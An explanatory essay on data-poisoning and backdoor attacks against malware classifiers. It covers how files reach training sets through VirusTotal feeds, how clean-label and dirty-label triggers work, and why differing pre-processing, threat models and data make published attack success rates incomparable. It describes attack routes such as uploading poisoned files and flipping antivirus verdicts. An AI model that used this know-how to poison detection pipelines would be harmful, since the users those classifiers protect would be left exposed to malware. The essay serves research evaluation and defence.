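# Comparing poisoning attacks on malware classifiers when studies differ in pre-processing, threat model and data

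## How malware classifiers are trained, poisoned and scored

A malware classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a computer file is malicious or benign. Security companies install these models on customers' machines to stop harmful programs before they run, usually alongside other protections. A static classifier judges a file from its contents alone, while a dynamic one runs the file in an isolated environment and records what it does. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) targets static models because so many commercial products rely on them.

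A poisoning attack alters a model's training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. Malware classifiers are exposed to this because they need so much data. Severi and colleagues estimate that a good one needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, more than most companies can gather alone. Companies therefore buy or download files from shared feeds, to which strangers contribute.

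### The path of one file

Suppose a developer releases a small photo viewer for Windows. It could enter a training set through the steps that *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes for its dataset of 3.2 million files. This example uses those steps because commercial pipelines are rarely open to inspection.

The route begins when somebody uploads the photo viewer to VirusTotal, a service that runs each submitted file through about 70 antivirus products and stores the verdicts. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that ordinary users can submit files, while data-feed subscribers and privileged users can also download samples and reports. An attacker can first enter the route here, without breaking in, by uploading a poisoned file as any user would.

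To label the files, Joyce and colleagues fetched antivirus results within 24 hours of each file's first submission and again at least 90 days later, because products often recognise new malware only after an update. A file with no detections after a re-scan counted as benign, which is the label the viewer gets. A file that five or more unrelated products flagged counted as malicious, and the researchers discarded everything in between. They also dropped near-duplicates of files they had already picked from the same week.

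Antivirus engines assign the label, not the uploader, so Severi and colleagues treat the clean-label attack, in which poisoned files keep their correct labels, as the natural one for this setting. But the engines' verdicts depend on the file's contents, which the attacker controls. Yang and colleagues found that very small changes to a file can reverse these verdicts while leaving most of what a classifier measures unchanged. An attacker can therefore also mount a dirty-label attack, in which poisoned files carry wrong labels, by causing the antivirus engines to assign those labels.

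Software converts each file into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In EMBER2024 the vector has 2,568 values, which describe properties such as the file's size, the frequency of each byte, the text strings it contains and the system functions it imports. Some properties, such as the names of imported functions, have no limit on their possible values, so the extraction code uses a hash function to sort the names into a fixed number of bins. The attacker has no access to this step, but it determines which changes to a file alter the model's input.

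Joyce and colleagues trained their classifier with LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They ran it for 500 rounds on 2,626,000 files, and the viewer would be one of those files. A company that hires an outside contractor to train its classifier gives attackers another opportunity, and Cina, Grosse and colleagues (2024) treat outsourced training as a separate attack scenario in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*. Severi and colleagues thought this scenario was a poor fit for security companies, which prefer to keep control of the training software.

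The trained model gives each file a score between 0 and 1, and files that score above a chosen threshold count as malware. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, the paper that introduced the first version of the dataset, reported that a threshold of 0.871 flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign files and caught about 93% of malware. With a lower threshold that allowed false alarms on up to 1% of benign files, the same model caught more than 98%. The 2025 baseline of Joyce and colleagues, tested on newer files, caught 94.48% at that 1% level. The false-alarm rate can also change when the same threshold is applied to different files. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, aimed for false alarms on 0.5% of benign files but measured 3.2% on their held-out test files.

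After deployment the model scores files on customers' machines. If the photo viewer's next version scores 0.12, it runs without interruption.

Malware changes and detection gets worse, so the company keeps retraining the model on fresh files. Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 560,000 new malware samples a day. Each round of retraining draws on the feeds again, which gives the attacker another chance. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, identify retraining on external or crowdsourced feeds as the opening for the attack they study. Using an existing classifier to label the new files adds another risk. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) simulates this arrangement, in which malware that the labelling classifier misses enters the next training set marked as benign.

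### What the model reads, and the common datasets

EMBER's vectors are hand-built, meaning experts decided in advance which properties of a file to measure. Other classifiers take the file's raw bytes and learn the useful patterns during training. Some read opcode sequences, which list the program's machine instructions in order without most of their details. Others read a graph of the program, for example one that links each function to the functions it calls. Some read an image made by laying out the bytes as rows of grey pixels.

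In 2018, Anderson and Roth trained MalConv, a neural network for raw bytes, on the files behind the first EMBER release. It caught 92.2% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, slightly less than their LightGBM model, though neither model was carefully tuned. The comparison matters for poisoning because two classifiers can perform almost equally well on ordinary files while relying on quite different information, so a change that affects one may have almost no effect on the other.

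Three public datasets come up repeatedly in the poisoning literature:

- EMBER is a series of feature vectors and labels, computed from Windows programs in its first two releases and from six file formats in EMBER2024.
- Drebin is a collection of Android apps, 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign.
- Contagio is a collection of PDF files, of which Severi and colleagues used 10,000, half of them malicious.

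The first two EMBER releases are easy to confuse because both appeared in 2018. The first has 2,351 values per file, and Severi and colleagues attacked models trained on it. The second, called "EMBER 2018", has 2,381.

### Three goals of a poisoning attack

The US standards institute NIST, in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning by what the attacker hopes to achieve. (It also lists attacks that tamper with the model itself.)

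An availability attack causes a general loss of accuracy. For example, Dolejš and colleagues added altered malware with the label "benign" to the training data of a LightGBM model. With 2.85% poison, the model's detection rate for malware fell from 94.72% to 86.03%. However, the threshold also rose from 0.597 to 0.794, and false alarms fell from 3.2% to 0.92% of benign files. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on any threshold, barely changed (0.9922 before, 0.9918 after). It seems likely that the poisoned model could still tell the two classes apart about as well as before, and that much of the loss came from the stricter threshold. The experiment was small, with 12,500 files, and performance stayed stable when the researchers gave the same kind of poisoned files their correct labels.

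A targeted attack tries to make the classifier mislabel one chosen file, which the attacker leaves unchanged. Yang and colleagues picked 30 malicious and 30 benign programs as targets and added altered relatives of each, with reversed labels, to the training data. The poison for each target made up 0.06% of the training data. Across eight classifiers, the poisoned models misclassified 92.08% of the targets on average. Average F1, a score that combines missed malware and false alarms, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, so an operator who checked only overall performance would have had little reason to suspect an attack. The labels came from 13 antivirus engines that the researchers ran themselves to approximate the labelling service VirusTotal, so the attack was not tested on VirusTotal itself.

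A backdoor is an association that a model learns between a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and a class. It takes effect on any file that contains the trigger, and only on those files. Utomo and colleagues added triggers to the feature vectors of benign training files, kept the correct labels, and measured how much malware with the same trigger the model classified as benign. With one way of setting the trigger and a poison rate of 1% on EMBER 2018, the attack succeeded on 98.87% of the malware when the poisoned files were benign programs that resembled malware, and on 69.68% when the researchers chose the benign programs at random. In both cases, the poisoned models still classified about 98% of ordinary test files correctly. The researchers did not build working programs that contained the trigger, so it is unclear how much of the effect would survive in real files.

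Terminology varies between papers. Cina and colleagues call availability attacks "indiscriminate", and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) counts backdoors as a kind of targeted attack. Readers should check whether "targeted" refers to a single file or to every file with a trigger.

### Poisoning and evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the file being tested, not the training data or the model. The attacker looks for a version of the malware that the model scores as benign.

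Availability and targeted attacks are easy to distinguish from evasion because they don't require altering the victim's test files. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also adds a trigger to the malware at test time, and this change alone might cause an unpoisoned model to misclassify it. To check for this, an experimenter can test the malware with its trigger on a clean model, trained in the same way but without the poison. If the clean model also misses the file, the miss can't be attributed to the poison.

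Attackers can also use evasion to make poisoned files. Dolejš and colleagues made theirs by first searching for malware that would evade a surrogate model, which an attacker trains to stand in for a victim model that cannot be inspected. Many companies may soon run their classifiers alongside drift detectors, which warn when incoming files no longer resemble the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested both kinds of attack on a detector and a classifier together and found that attacks aimed at the classifier work differently on the detector, so a success rate for the classifier alone does not show whether the whole system would miss the file.

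### The basic measures

Let D be the clean training files and P the poisoned files added to them, with |D| and |P| for their numbers. Let A be the attacked test files that the clean model classifies correctly. Four formulas then cover most of what poisoning studies report:

poison rate = |P| / (|D| + |P|)

attack success rate = files in A that the poisoned model classifies as the attacker wants / |A|

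clean accuracy = unaltered test files classified correctly / all unaltered test files

false positive rate = benign test files classified as malware / all benign test files

Suppose a company has 99,000 clean training files, and an attacker adds 1,000 benign files that contain a trigger. The poison rate is 1,000 / 100,000, or 1%. The company tests on 10,000 benign and 10,000 malicious files without the trigger. The experimenter also prepares 500 malware files with the trigger, all of which the clean model detects.

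| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Benign files flagged, of 10,000 | 100 | 110 |
| Ordinary malware detected, of 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,480 |
| Clean accuracy | 97.00% | 96.85% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Malware with trigger detected, of 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Attack success rate | not applicable | 80% |

The poisoned model lets through 400 of the 500 attacked files, or 80%. Clean accuracy falls by 0.15 percentage points, or 30 files in 20,000. A company would struggle to notice this drop because retraining produces differences of that size anyway. In the EMBER 2018 experiments of Utomo and colleagues, the standard deviation of clean accuracy over three runs was as high as 0.26 points.

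Suppose the company lowers its threshold without changing the model. The poisoned model might then flag 300 benign files instead of 110 and detect 250 of the 500 attacked files instead of 100. The attack success rate drops from 80% to 50% and the false positive rate rises to 3%, although the training set and the poison in it are the same. Readers need the false positive rate for each threshold to interpret either success rate properly.

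Some studies count the budget or the successes differently from these formulas. Severi and colleagues report the poisoned model's accuracy on malware that carries the trigger, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Their best attack on LightGBM used 6,000 poisoned files, let the attacker change any feature, and brought that accuracy below 3% on average. Because they counted only malware that the clean model had recognised, this corresponds to an attack success rate above 97%.

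## Why two published success rates do not rank two attacks

The attack that left LightGBM detecting less than 3% of triggered malware used Windows programs from EMBER and a poison rate of 1%. Severi and colleagues also attacked a classifier for the PDF files in Contagio, which still detected 21.09% at a poison rate of 1.5%, and one for the Android apps in Drebin, which detected 42.9% at 2%. These results alone do not show that Windows classifiers are the easiest to poison and Android classifiers the hardest, even though the Windows attack used the lowest poison rate.

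The three experiments differed in much more than the type of file, though:

| | EMBER | Contagio | Drebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training | 10,000 PDF files in total | 129,013 Android apps in total |
| Features per file | 2,351 | 135 | Over 545,000, all yes-or-no |
| Model | LightGBM | Random forest | Linear SVM |
| Features in the trigger | 8 | 30 | 30 |
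| Trigger strategy | Independent | Combined | Combined |
| Attacker's powers | Can change any feature and inspect the model | Can change only what an editing tool can alter in a working PDF | Can only add entries to an app's manifest, and cannot inspect the model |
| Poison rate | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Triggered malware still detected | 2.8% | 21.09% | 42.9% |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and a linear SVM adds up a weight for each feature. The Independent strategy picks each part of the trigger separately, while the Combined strategy looks for a combination that benign files already contain. The attack therefore also differed between the first column and the other two.

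No two columns differ in only one row, so the results can't show which difference caused the gap. Bugs in the PDF editing tool also limited which files the researchers could poison, and they suspect that this and the small dataset made the results vary widely between runs at low poison rates.

Another result in the same paper shows how much a single row can matter. When Severi and colleagues tested defences on EMBER, they restricted the attacker to 17 features that software can change in a working program. With the Combined strategy and 1% poison, LightGBM still detected 83.2% of the malware with the trigger, compared with 0.06% when the attacker could use any 16 features. If we use the restricted result, EMBER goes from the most affected of the three datasets to the least affected, and its poison rate is the lowest of the three in both cases.

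### The argument

It helps to write a measured success rate as a function of everything that can change it:

success rate = f(attack, pre-processing, model, threat model, data, budget, measure)

Everything after the attack belongs to the test conditions. The boundary between the attack and the test conditions is sometimes a matter of choice. For example, trigger size is part of the attack if the attacker picks it, and part of the budget if the experimenter limits it.

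The case against ranking attacks by their published rates has three premises:

1. The test conditions affect the measured result.
2. The size of that effect depends on the attack. Statisticians call this an interaction.
3. Two published studies usually share few of their test conditions.

If all three are true, the difference between two published results does not identify the difference between the two attacks. To see why, suppose that one study tests attack A under condition 1 and another tests attack B under condition 2. The published difference is the sum of two parts:

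f(A, 1) − f(B, 2) = [f(A, 1) − f(B, 1)] + [f(B, 1) − f(B, 2)]

The first bracket is the advantage of A over B under the same conditions, which is what the reader wants to know. The second bracket is the effect of the conditions on B. Neither study measured f(B, 1), which appears in both brackets.

In this invented example, the two studies published 90% for A and 60% for B, and somebody later ran the two missing experiments:

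| Success rate | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90% (published) | 40% |
| Attack B | 95% | 60% (published) |

B beats A by 5 points under condition 1 and by 20 points under condition 2. The published rates put A ahead by 30 points because A was tested under condition 1 and B under condition 2. In the formula, this is 30 = −5 + 35, since A's rate is 5 points lower than B's under condition 1, and B's rate is 35 points higher under condition 1 than under condition 2.

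Given the first and third premises, a reader cannot assume that the 30-point gap measures a difference between the attacks. The second premise rules out measuring the effect of the conditions on one attack and correcting the other attack's result by the same amount. In the example, A's success rate falls by 50 points between condition 1 and condition 2. Adding 50 points to B's published 60% would give B a success rate of 110% under condition 1.

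Comparing published success rates can also mislead for malware attacks. Whether the attack by Utomo and colleagues ranks above the older one by Severi and colleagues depends on which trigger size the reader picks. Both attacks used 1% poison and correct labels. Utomo and colleagues reached 98.87%, while Severi and colleagues reached 97.2% with a trigger of 8 features and 99.98% with 16. The two teams also used different datasets, which makes the rates even harder to compare.

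### Three questions that one ranking confuses

Researchers who develop attacks usually want to know which attack is stronger for the same attacker. To find out, they need to compare attacks with the same goal and keep the test conditions fixed, changing only the attack. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares backdoors with label flipping, an availability attack that relies on wrong labels, on two datasets of small images. The backdoors succeeded at least 96.67% of the time, while clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points on the first dataset and fell by at most 3.3 points on the second. Comparing the two attacks by clean accuracy would make the backdoors look nearly harmless, and they can't be compared by attack success rate because label flipping has no trigger to test.

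A security company is more likely to ask which training pipeline is more exposed. That comparison keeps the attacker fixed and changes the pipeline, but the experimenter must decide whether the attacker may adapt to each pipeline. Severi and colleagues also attacked EmberNN, a neural network they trained on the same EMBER features as LightGBM. With 6,000 poisoned files and a 16-feature trigger, the Independent strategy reduced detection of triggered malware to 0.02% for LightGBM and 36.76% for EmberNN. The Combined strategy reduced EmberNN's detection to 11.09%. EmberNN's advantage was therefore about 37 percentage points when the attacker used the Independent strategy on both models, but about 11 when the attacker used the better strategy for each.

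Someone planning a defence budget may instead want to know which attack is more likely in practice. A success rate gives only the chance that an attack works once someone carries it out. The likelihood also depends on how many attackers could carry it out, what it would cost them and whether an easier method would do. Severi and colleagues added triggers suited to their attack on LightGBM to 100 malware files, and only 47 of the files could carry the trigger and still behave maliciously. An attacker with a fixed set of malware would care about that number as much as about the success rate.

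Success rates also depend on how much of the training data the attacker is assumed to control. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) examined the first 100 Google Images results for each of ten search terms and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the term. They point out that in a dataset with 1,000 classes, an attacker who poisoned 10% of one class would control only 0.01% of the data, far less than most experiments assume. These numbers do not carry over to malware feeds, where one person can submit many files, but the question of how much data an attacker could realistically supply still applies.

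*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) also reports results for practical and ideal settings separately. It covers federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, and runs up to six backdoor attacks under one threat model, with poison ratios from 1% to 10%.

### What happened when researchers re-ran image attacks

Image classifiers are good for testing the premises because several teams have re-run others' attacks on them under the same conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues began with four clean-label attacks. Feature Collision and Convex Polytope are targeted attacks, while Clean Label Backdoor and Hidden Trigger Backdoor use a small patch as a trigger.

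The original experiments had little in common. They used 50, 5, 500 and 800 poisoned images respectively, and three different network designs. The paper that introduced Convex Polytope did compare it with Feature Collision, but it set a hard limit on changes to each pixel for Convex Polytope and only penalized large changes for Feature Collision.

Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt each original experiment and ran it 100 times with randomly chosen images. Then they changed one condition at a time:

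| Success rate after one change | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original conditions) | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard modern training | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18, a common network, as the victim | 4% | 88% (no change) | 80% | 18% |
| Tighter limit on changes to pixels | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Network pre-trained on separate images | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
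| Victim's network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (no change) | 2% |

Two cells show no change because the original experiment already met that condition. (For Convex Polytope with standard training, the main text gives 19.09% and the appendix 12%.)

The first premise clearly holds for these attacks. Replacing the victim's network cut Feature Collision's success rate from 92% to 4%, and standard training cut Clean Label Backdoor's from 86% to 1%. The evidence for the second premise is weaker so far. The same change had very different effects on different attacks, but each attack's original conditions were different, which could explain part of the contrast.

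The researchers then built a benchmark that tested every attack under the same conditions. In one part, the victim took a network already trained on other images and retrained only its last layer on 2,500 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The attacker could alter 25 of them. A second version used TinyImageNet, which has more classes, and allowed 250 poisoned images. They also added Bullseye Polytope, a newer targeted attack.

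| Success rate | CIFAR-10, network known | CIFAR-10, network unknown | TinyImageNet, network known | TinyImageNet, network unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 3% | 1% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 3% | 0.5% |

When the attacker knew the network, Convex Polytope beat Feature Collision by 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and lost to it by 35 on TinyImageNet. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so chance could plausibly produce the 11-point gap but not the 35-point one. The main text and online leaderboard of Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues give CIFAR-10 success rates of 33% for Convex Polytope and 22% for Feature Collision, but the appendix gives 24% and 16%. We can be confident that the gap between the attacks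 depends on the dataset, but less confident, from this pair of results alone, that the dataset changes which attack does better.

Two further experiments settle the matter for these attacks. In the first, the researchers kept the CIFAR-10 benchmark as it was and kept the poison rate at 1%, but changed the size of the training set:

| Training images (poisoned images) | 500 (5) | 2,500 (25) | 10,000 (100) | 50,000 (500) |
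|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 2.3% | 22% | 23% | 18% |
| Convex Polytope | 19% | 33% | 19% | 4% |

Convex Polytope had a clearly higher success rate than Feature Collision when the training set held 500 images, but a clearly lower one when it held 50,000. In the second experiment, the training set stayed at 2,500 images and the number of poisoned images rose from 25 to 250, at which point Feature Collision reached 93% and Convex Polytope 49%. Two careful teams could therefore have tested both attacks on the same pictures and the same network and still published opposite rankings.

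*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison. It tests 12 backdoor attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four network designs, with poison ratios from 0.1% to 10%, for a total of 11,492 combinations of attack and defence.

The effect of network design depended on the attack. BadNets, which places a fixed patch on each image, was especially effective against the network VGG19-BN. Three attacks that adapt the trigger to each image generally did worse on VGG19-BN than on the other two networks tested. The researchers suggest that shortcut connections between layers, which VGG19-BN lacks, may amplify a backdoor's signal, but they call their analysis preliminary.

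Without a defence, more poison usually meant more success. Against defences that retrain the model on a small set of clean images, success first rose with the poison ratio and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues examined one attack to find out why. With 5% poison, the model classified 99% of the clean retraining images correctly before the defence began, so retraining hardly changed it. With 10% poison, it classified only 92% correctly, and retraining changed it much more. A study of undefended models and a study of defended ones could therefore reach different conclusions about whether doubling the poison helps the attacker.

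Claims about defences have a similar problem. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, tested 16 methods for removing backdoors in 122,236 experiments, covering eight attacks, three datasets and four network designs. Most of the newer methods offered no substantial improvement over two older ones. Since papers on new defences normally report progress over earlier work, much of that progress probably depended on each paper's test conditions.

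A recent example comes from object detection, where a model locates and names the objects in a picture. *BadDet+* (2026) presents an attack that makes a detector miss objects, and compares it with an earlier attack, UBA, on three detectors. BadDet+ scored 98.46% to UBA's 44.35% on Faster R-CNN, and 96.95% to 28.65% on FCOS. On DINO, UBA was slightly ahead, at 97.88% to 97.59%. The BadDet+ team ran both attacks and may have tuned its own more carefully. That could have widened the first two gaps, but it could not explain why the gap disappeared on DINO.

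The same experiment shows how the choice of measure affects the result. The original evaluation of UBA used mean average precision, a score for how well the detector locates and names objects, and counted a low score on triggered images as a success for the attack. By that measure UBA did well against all three detectors, which scored 4.89 or lower. But the score can fall for reasons other than missed objects. FCOS scored 4.89, yet the attack's success rate on it was only 28.65%.

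None of this shows how large the effects are for malware classifiers, but the appendix of Severi and colleagues contains a malware example of the second premise, with each figure averaged over five runs. On LightGBM, with 6,000 poisoned files and 8 trigger features, the Independent strategy was stronger. The model detected 2.8% of triggered malware, compared with 23.7% under the Combined strategy. On EmberNN, also with 6,000 poisoned files but with 16 trigger features, the Combined strategy was stronger by more than 25 percentage points. Adding more poison also had opposite effects on the two models. With the Independent strategy and 16 features, going from 3,000 to 12,000 poisoned files reduced LightGBM's detection rate from 0.99% to 0.01% but raised EmberNN's from 21% to 54%.

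### When a comparison still works

Differing conditions do not make every comparison worthless. Some inferences survive them, provided that certain assumptions hold.

A large gap between two published success rates can still show that attack A is stronger than attack B under A's condition, if the gap is larger than any increase that condition could give B. Suppose A succeeds 95% of the time under condition 1 and B succeeds 5% of the time under condition 2. If we know that moving from condition 2 to condition 1 would raise B's success rate by at most d points, then by the formula from earlier in this section, A's advantage over B under condition 1 is at least the published gap minus d. If d is 20, that advantage is at least 70 points.

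Changing the experimental conditions can greatly change an attack's success rate. A single change moved Feature Collision by 88 points, and restricting the attacker moved the Combined strategy on EMBER by 83. A large gap between two attacks can also nearly disappear when the threat model changes. Bullseye Polytope beat Clean Label Backdoor by 80 points on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew the victim's network, but by only 2 points when the attacker did not. A large gap between published rates is good evidence that one attack is stronger if the two studies differ in only a few conditions and somebody has measured how much those conditions matter. Otherwise, it is a reason to test both attacks under the same conditions.

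Two attacks can be compared more reliably when the weaker attacker does better and everything else is equal. On EmberNN with 16 trigger features, the Combined strategy left a detection rate of 11.7% with 3,000 poisoned files, while the Independent strategy left 36.8% with 6,000. An attacker who can poison 6,000 files can also poison only 3,000, and so should prefer the Combined strategy. The same reasoning applies to knowledge, because an attacker who can inspect the model can also carry out an attack that doesn't require inspecting it.

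This inference works only if one attacker can do everything the other can. It fails if one has more poison and the other knows more about the model. It also applies only to the conditions the experiments shared, so the EmberNN result gives no reason to prefer the Combined strategy on LightGBM, where it was the weaker of the two with 8 trigger features.

Many papers compare a new attack with an older one, so readers can compare two new attacks indirectly when their studies share a baseline. This method assumes that each attack's advantage over the baseline would have been the same in both studies, which contradicts the second premise. If A beats the baseline by 20 points in one study and B beats it by 10 points in another, the method estimates that A is 10 points better than B. Medical researchers use it for drugs that no trial has tested against each other. It removes only those effects of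 the conditions that are the same for the baseline and the new attack.

We can test the method on the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, with Feature Collision as the baseline and an attacker who knows the network. Suppose one study had tested Hidden Trigger Backdoor on CIFAR-10 and another had tested Convex Polytope on TinyImageNet. Hidden Trigger Backdoor scored 12 points below the baseline (10% against 22%), and Convex Polytope scored 35 points below it (14% against 49%). The indirect comparison therefore puts Hidden Trigger Backdoor ahead by 23 points. But in the direct comparisons, Convex Polytope had the higher success rate on both CIFAR-10 (33% against 10%) and TinyImageNet (14% against 3%).

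Indirect comparison works better when the studies have similar data, models and attackers, and when comparisons through several shared baselines give the same result. Each baseline also has to be the same attack with the same settings in both studies, not just an attack with the same name.

With enough studies, a statistician could fit a regression that predicts the success rate from the attack and the test conditions. This can work if different teams have tested each attack under a range of conditions, and if the conditions are not strongly correlated with particular attacks. If each attack has been tested only in its authors' own set-up, the regression cannot separate the effect of the attack from that of the set-up, however many papers it includes.

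Estimating interactions also takes a lot of data. With ten attacks and the six test conditions, each simplified to two possible values, a regression that lets every condition affect every attack differently has 70 coefficients, even without interactions between the conditions. Researchers are also more likely to publish the settings in which their attack worked, and adding more papers won't remove that bias. Regression is much better suited to a planned benchmark such as BackdoorBench, whose designers decided in advance which combinations to run.

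Finally, some claims don't need a ranking. Severi and colleagues wanted to show that a clean-label backdoor can work on feature-based malware classifiers, and one well-controlled success is enough for that, whether the success rate was 97% on EMBER or 57% on Drebin. Their practical tests also support the claim that the poisoned files can keep their correct labels. They ran the altered benign programs in an isolated environment and scanned them with two commercial antivirus products, and none was identified as malicious.

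A successful experiment shows that an attack is possible under the conditions tested. To show that it is possible against a particular company, researchers would have to reproduce how that company collects files, labels them and trains its model. Failures are harder to generalise than successes. Someone who tested Feature Collision only on ResNet-18 would have seen it succeed 4% of the time and might have dismissed it, although it reached 92% on another network.

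## Feature pre-processing: how the same file becomes a different target

Pre-processing covers every step that turns a file into a model's numerical input. It comes first among the test conditions because it determines how an attack changes that input. The same change to the same program can have different results because one company's software may turn the change into a distinctive pattern while another's discards it.

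### Extraction

An extractor reads only some parts of a file, so a pattern in any other part never reaches the model. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang and colleagues describe an earlier attack, AndroVenom, that relied on this. It changed a part of Android apps that antivirus products scan but common extractors, including Drebin's, skip, so the apps' labels changed while their feature vectors stayed the same. A company whose extractor read that part would not have the blind spot the attack depends on.

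Some pipelines might also clean files before extraction. *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors* (D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues, 2023) discusses a proposal to overwrite with zeros every program section that contains no code. This would erase all the triggers in the paper's own experiments, which sat outside the code. It would probably also erase useful evidence, since malware authors often hide encrypted or compressed code in unusual sections. The proposal's original test found no loss of accuracy, but most of the programs tested were not compressed or encrypted in this way.

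Networks that read raw bytes learn to extract features themselves. D'Onghia and colleagues added a fixed sequence of 2,000 bytes to correctly labelled benign programs and retrained two such networks, AvastNet and MalConv. AvastNet's highest miss rate on malware containing the same sequence was 39.4%, at a poison rate of 5%. MalConv's never exceeded 8.5%, even at a poison rate of 30%. The researchers suspect that pooling, which keeps only the strongest signals from a stretch of the file, filtered out the sequence.

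They then defined the trigger by MalConv's internal features instead of by bytes. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network and used 0.1% poison, all 4,000 malware files with the trigger went undetected. This attack required much more knowledge than the byte trigger did, so the difference between the two results can't be attributed to extraction alone. When the attacker did not know the network's weights, the best result was 38%.

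### Hashing

EMBER's extractor hashes the names of imported functions into bins. Suppose a simpler extractor has four bins, a clean program gives the counts (2, 1, 0, 3), and the attacker's pattern adds two function names:

| Where the two names land | New vector | Effect on the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the third bin | (2, 1, 2, 3) | Stronger: an empty bin now holds 2 |
| One in the first bin, one in the fourth | (3, 1, 0, 4) | Weaker: two bins that were already in use rise by 1 |
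| Both in the third bin, with opposite signs | (2, 1, 0, 3) | Erased: the vector has not changed |

The last row applies to a common variant of hashing that adds some entries and subtracts others, so that collisions tend to cancel out. Changing the hash function or the number of bins is enough to move an attack from one row to another.

Collisions also affect files the attacker never touched. In the first row, any program with two other names in the third bin has the same pattern. If many benign programs share the pattern, it is no longer distinctive. If some malware has it, the poisoned model may miss that malware too, and the damage will appear in the ordinary test results.

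### Selection

Feature selection drops features that seem to contribute little. Suppose a company has 100,000 training apps, and an attacker has poisoned 500 of them by adding a trigger, a permission that no other app requests. If the company keeps only features that occur in at least 1% of apps, it drops the permission, which occurs in 0.5%. The model is then trained without the trigger, so the attack fails. With 1,500 poisoned apps, or a cut-off of 0.1%, the permission stays. Selection may then help the attacker, because fewer other features remain to offset the trigger.

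Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, tested a more elaborate feature-selection method on Android apps. They added features that no other app had and then ran L1 regularisation, which keeps only the features that a linear classifier needs. Only some of the new features survived, and adding more poisoned apps or more new features did not clearly increase the number that did.

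However, when the researchers adapted the poison to feature selection, 14 of 16 new features survived and the retrained network detected only 0.3% of the malware with the trigger. With a different choice of benign apps, the same adaptation preserved 7 features on average, and the network still detected 26.3% of that malware. A success rate measured for an attacker who ignores feature selection is therefore a poor guide to the success of one who plans for it.

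### Scaling

Rescaling a feature usually makes no difference to a decision tree, which only compares the value with a cut-off. A neural network or a linear SVM multiplies the value by a weight, so its size matters. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, and the trigger sets it to 62. After standardisation, the network receives (62 − 2) / 3 = 20, far outside the normal range. If the company caps the feature at 9 before applying the same scaling, the network receives about 2.3, which is high but not extraordinary.

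Tian and colleagues tried a stronger version of this on a neural network with EMBER features. They capped extreme values, divided features with very many values into 100 segments, and merged segments that contained few files. Without this pre-processing, 30 poisoned files reduced detection of triggered malware to 0.018%. With it, detection was still 41.5% after 2,000 poisoned files, even though the attacker knew about the pre-processing and could now change any feature. Accuracy on ordinary files stayed at about 99.2%.

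### Duplicate removal

There is much less evidence on duplicates. Yang and colleagues list duplicate filtering among the safeguards they did not test, although it could matter a great deal for their attack, Bi-Iocane. For each target, they added one poisoned file and several slightly altered variants. A filter for exact duplicates would not remove the variants, since each is different. A filter for near-duplicates might keep only one file per target. The smallest number they tested was five, so their results do not show whether the attack would still work after such filtering.

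Removing duplicates can also raise the poison rate. If 1,000 of 100,000 training files are poisoned and the company removes 40,000 clean duplicates, the rate rises from 1% to 1.67%.

### From a vector back to a file

Many experiments edit the feature vector instead of the file, which is faster. Let φ be the feature extractor, z a file and x = φ(z) its vector. The experimenter adds a change δ and trains the model on x + δ. This represents a real attack only if the attacker can make a working file z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ.

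Finding such a file is the inverse feature-mapping problem. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), by Pierazzi and colleagues, explains why it has no general solution. The feature mapping φ is usually neither injective nor surjective, so several files can produce the same vector and some vectors correspond to no file.

In EMBER, for example, one feature counts a program's sections and another counts its writable sections. An experimenter can write a feature vector with 8 sections, 10 of them writable, but nobody can build a program that matches it. An attacker who adds a writable section to a real program also raises the total section count. If x is the original feature vector, δ the intended change and η the side effects, the model receives x + δ + η instead of x + δ.

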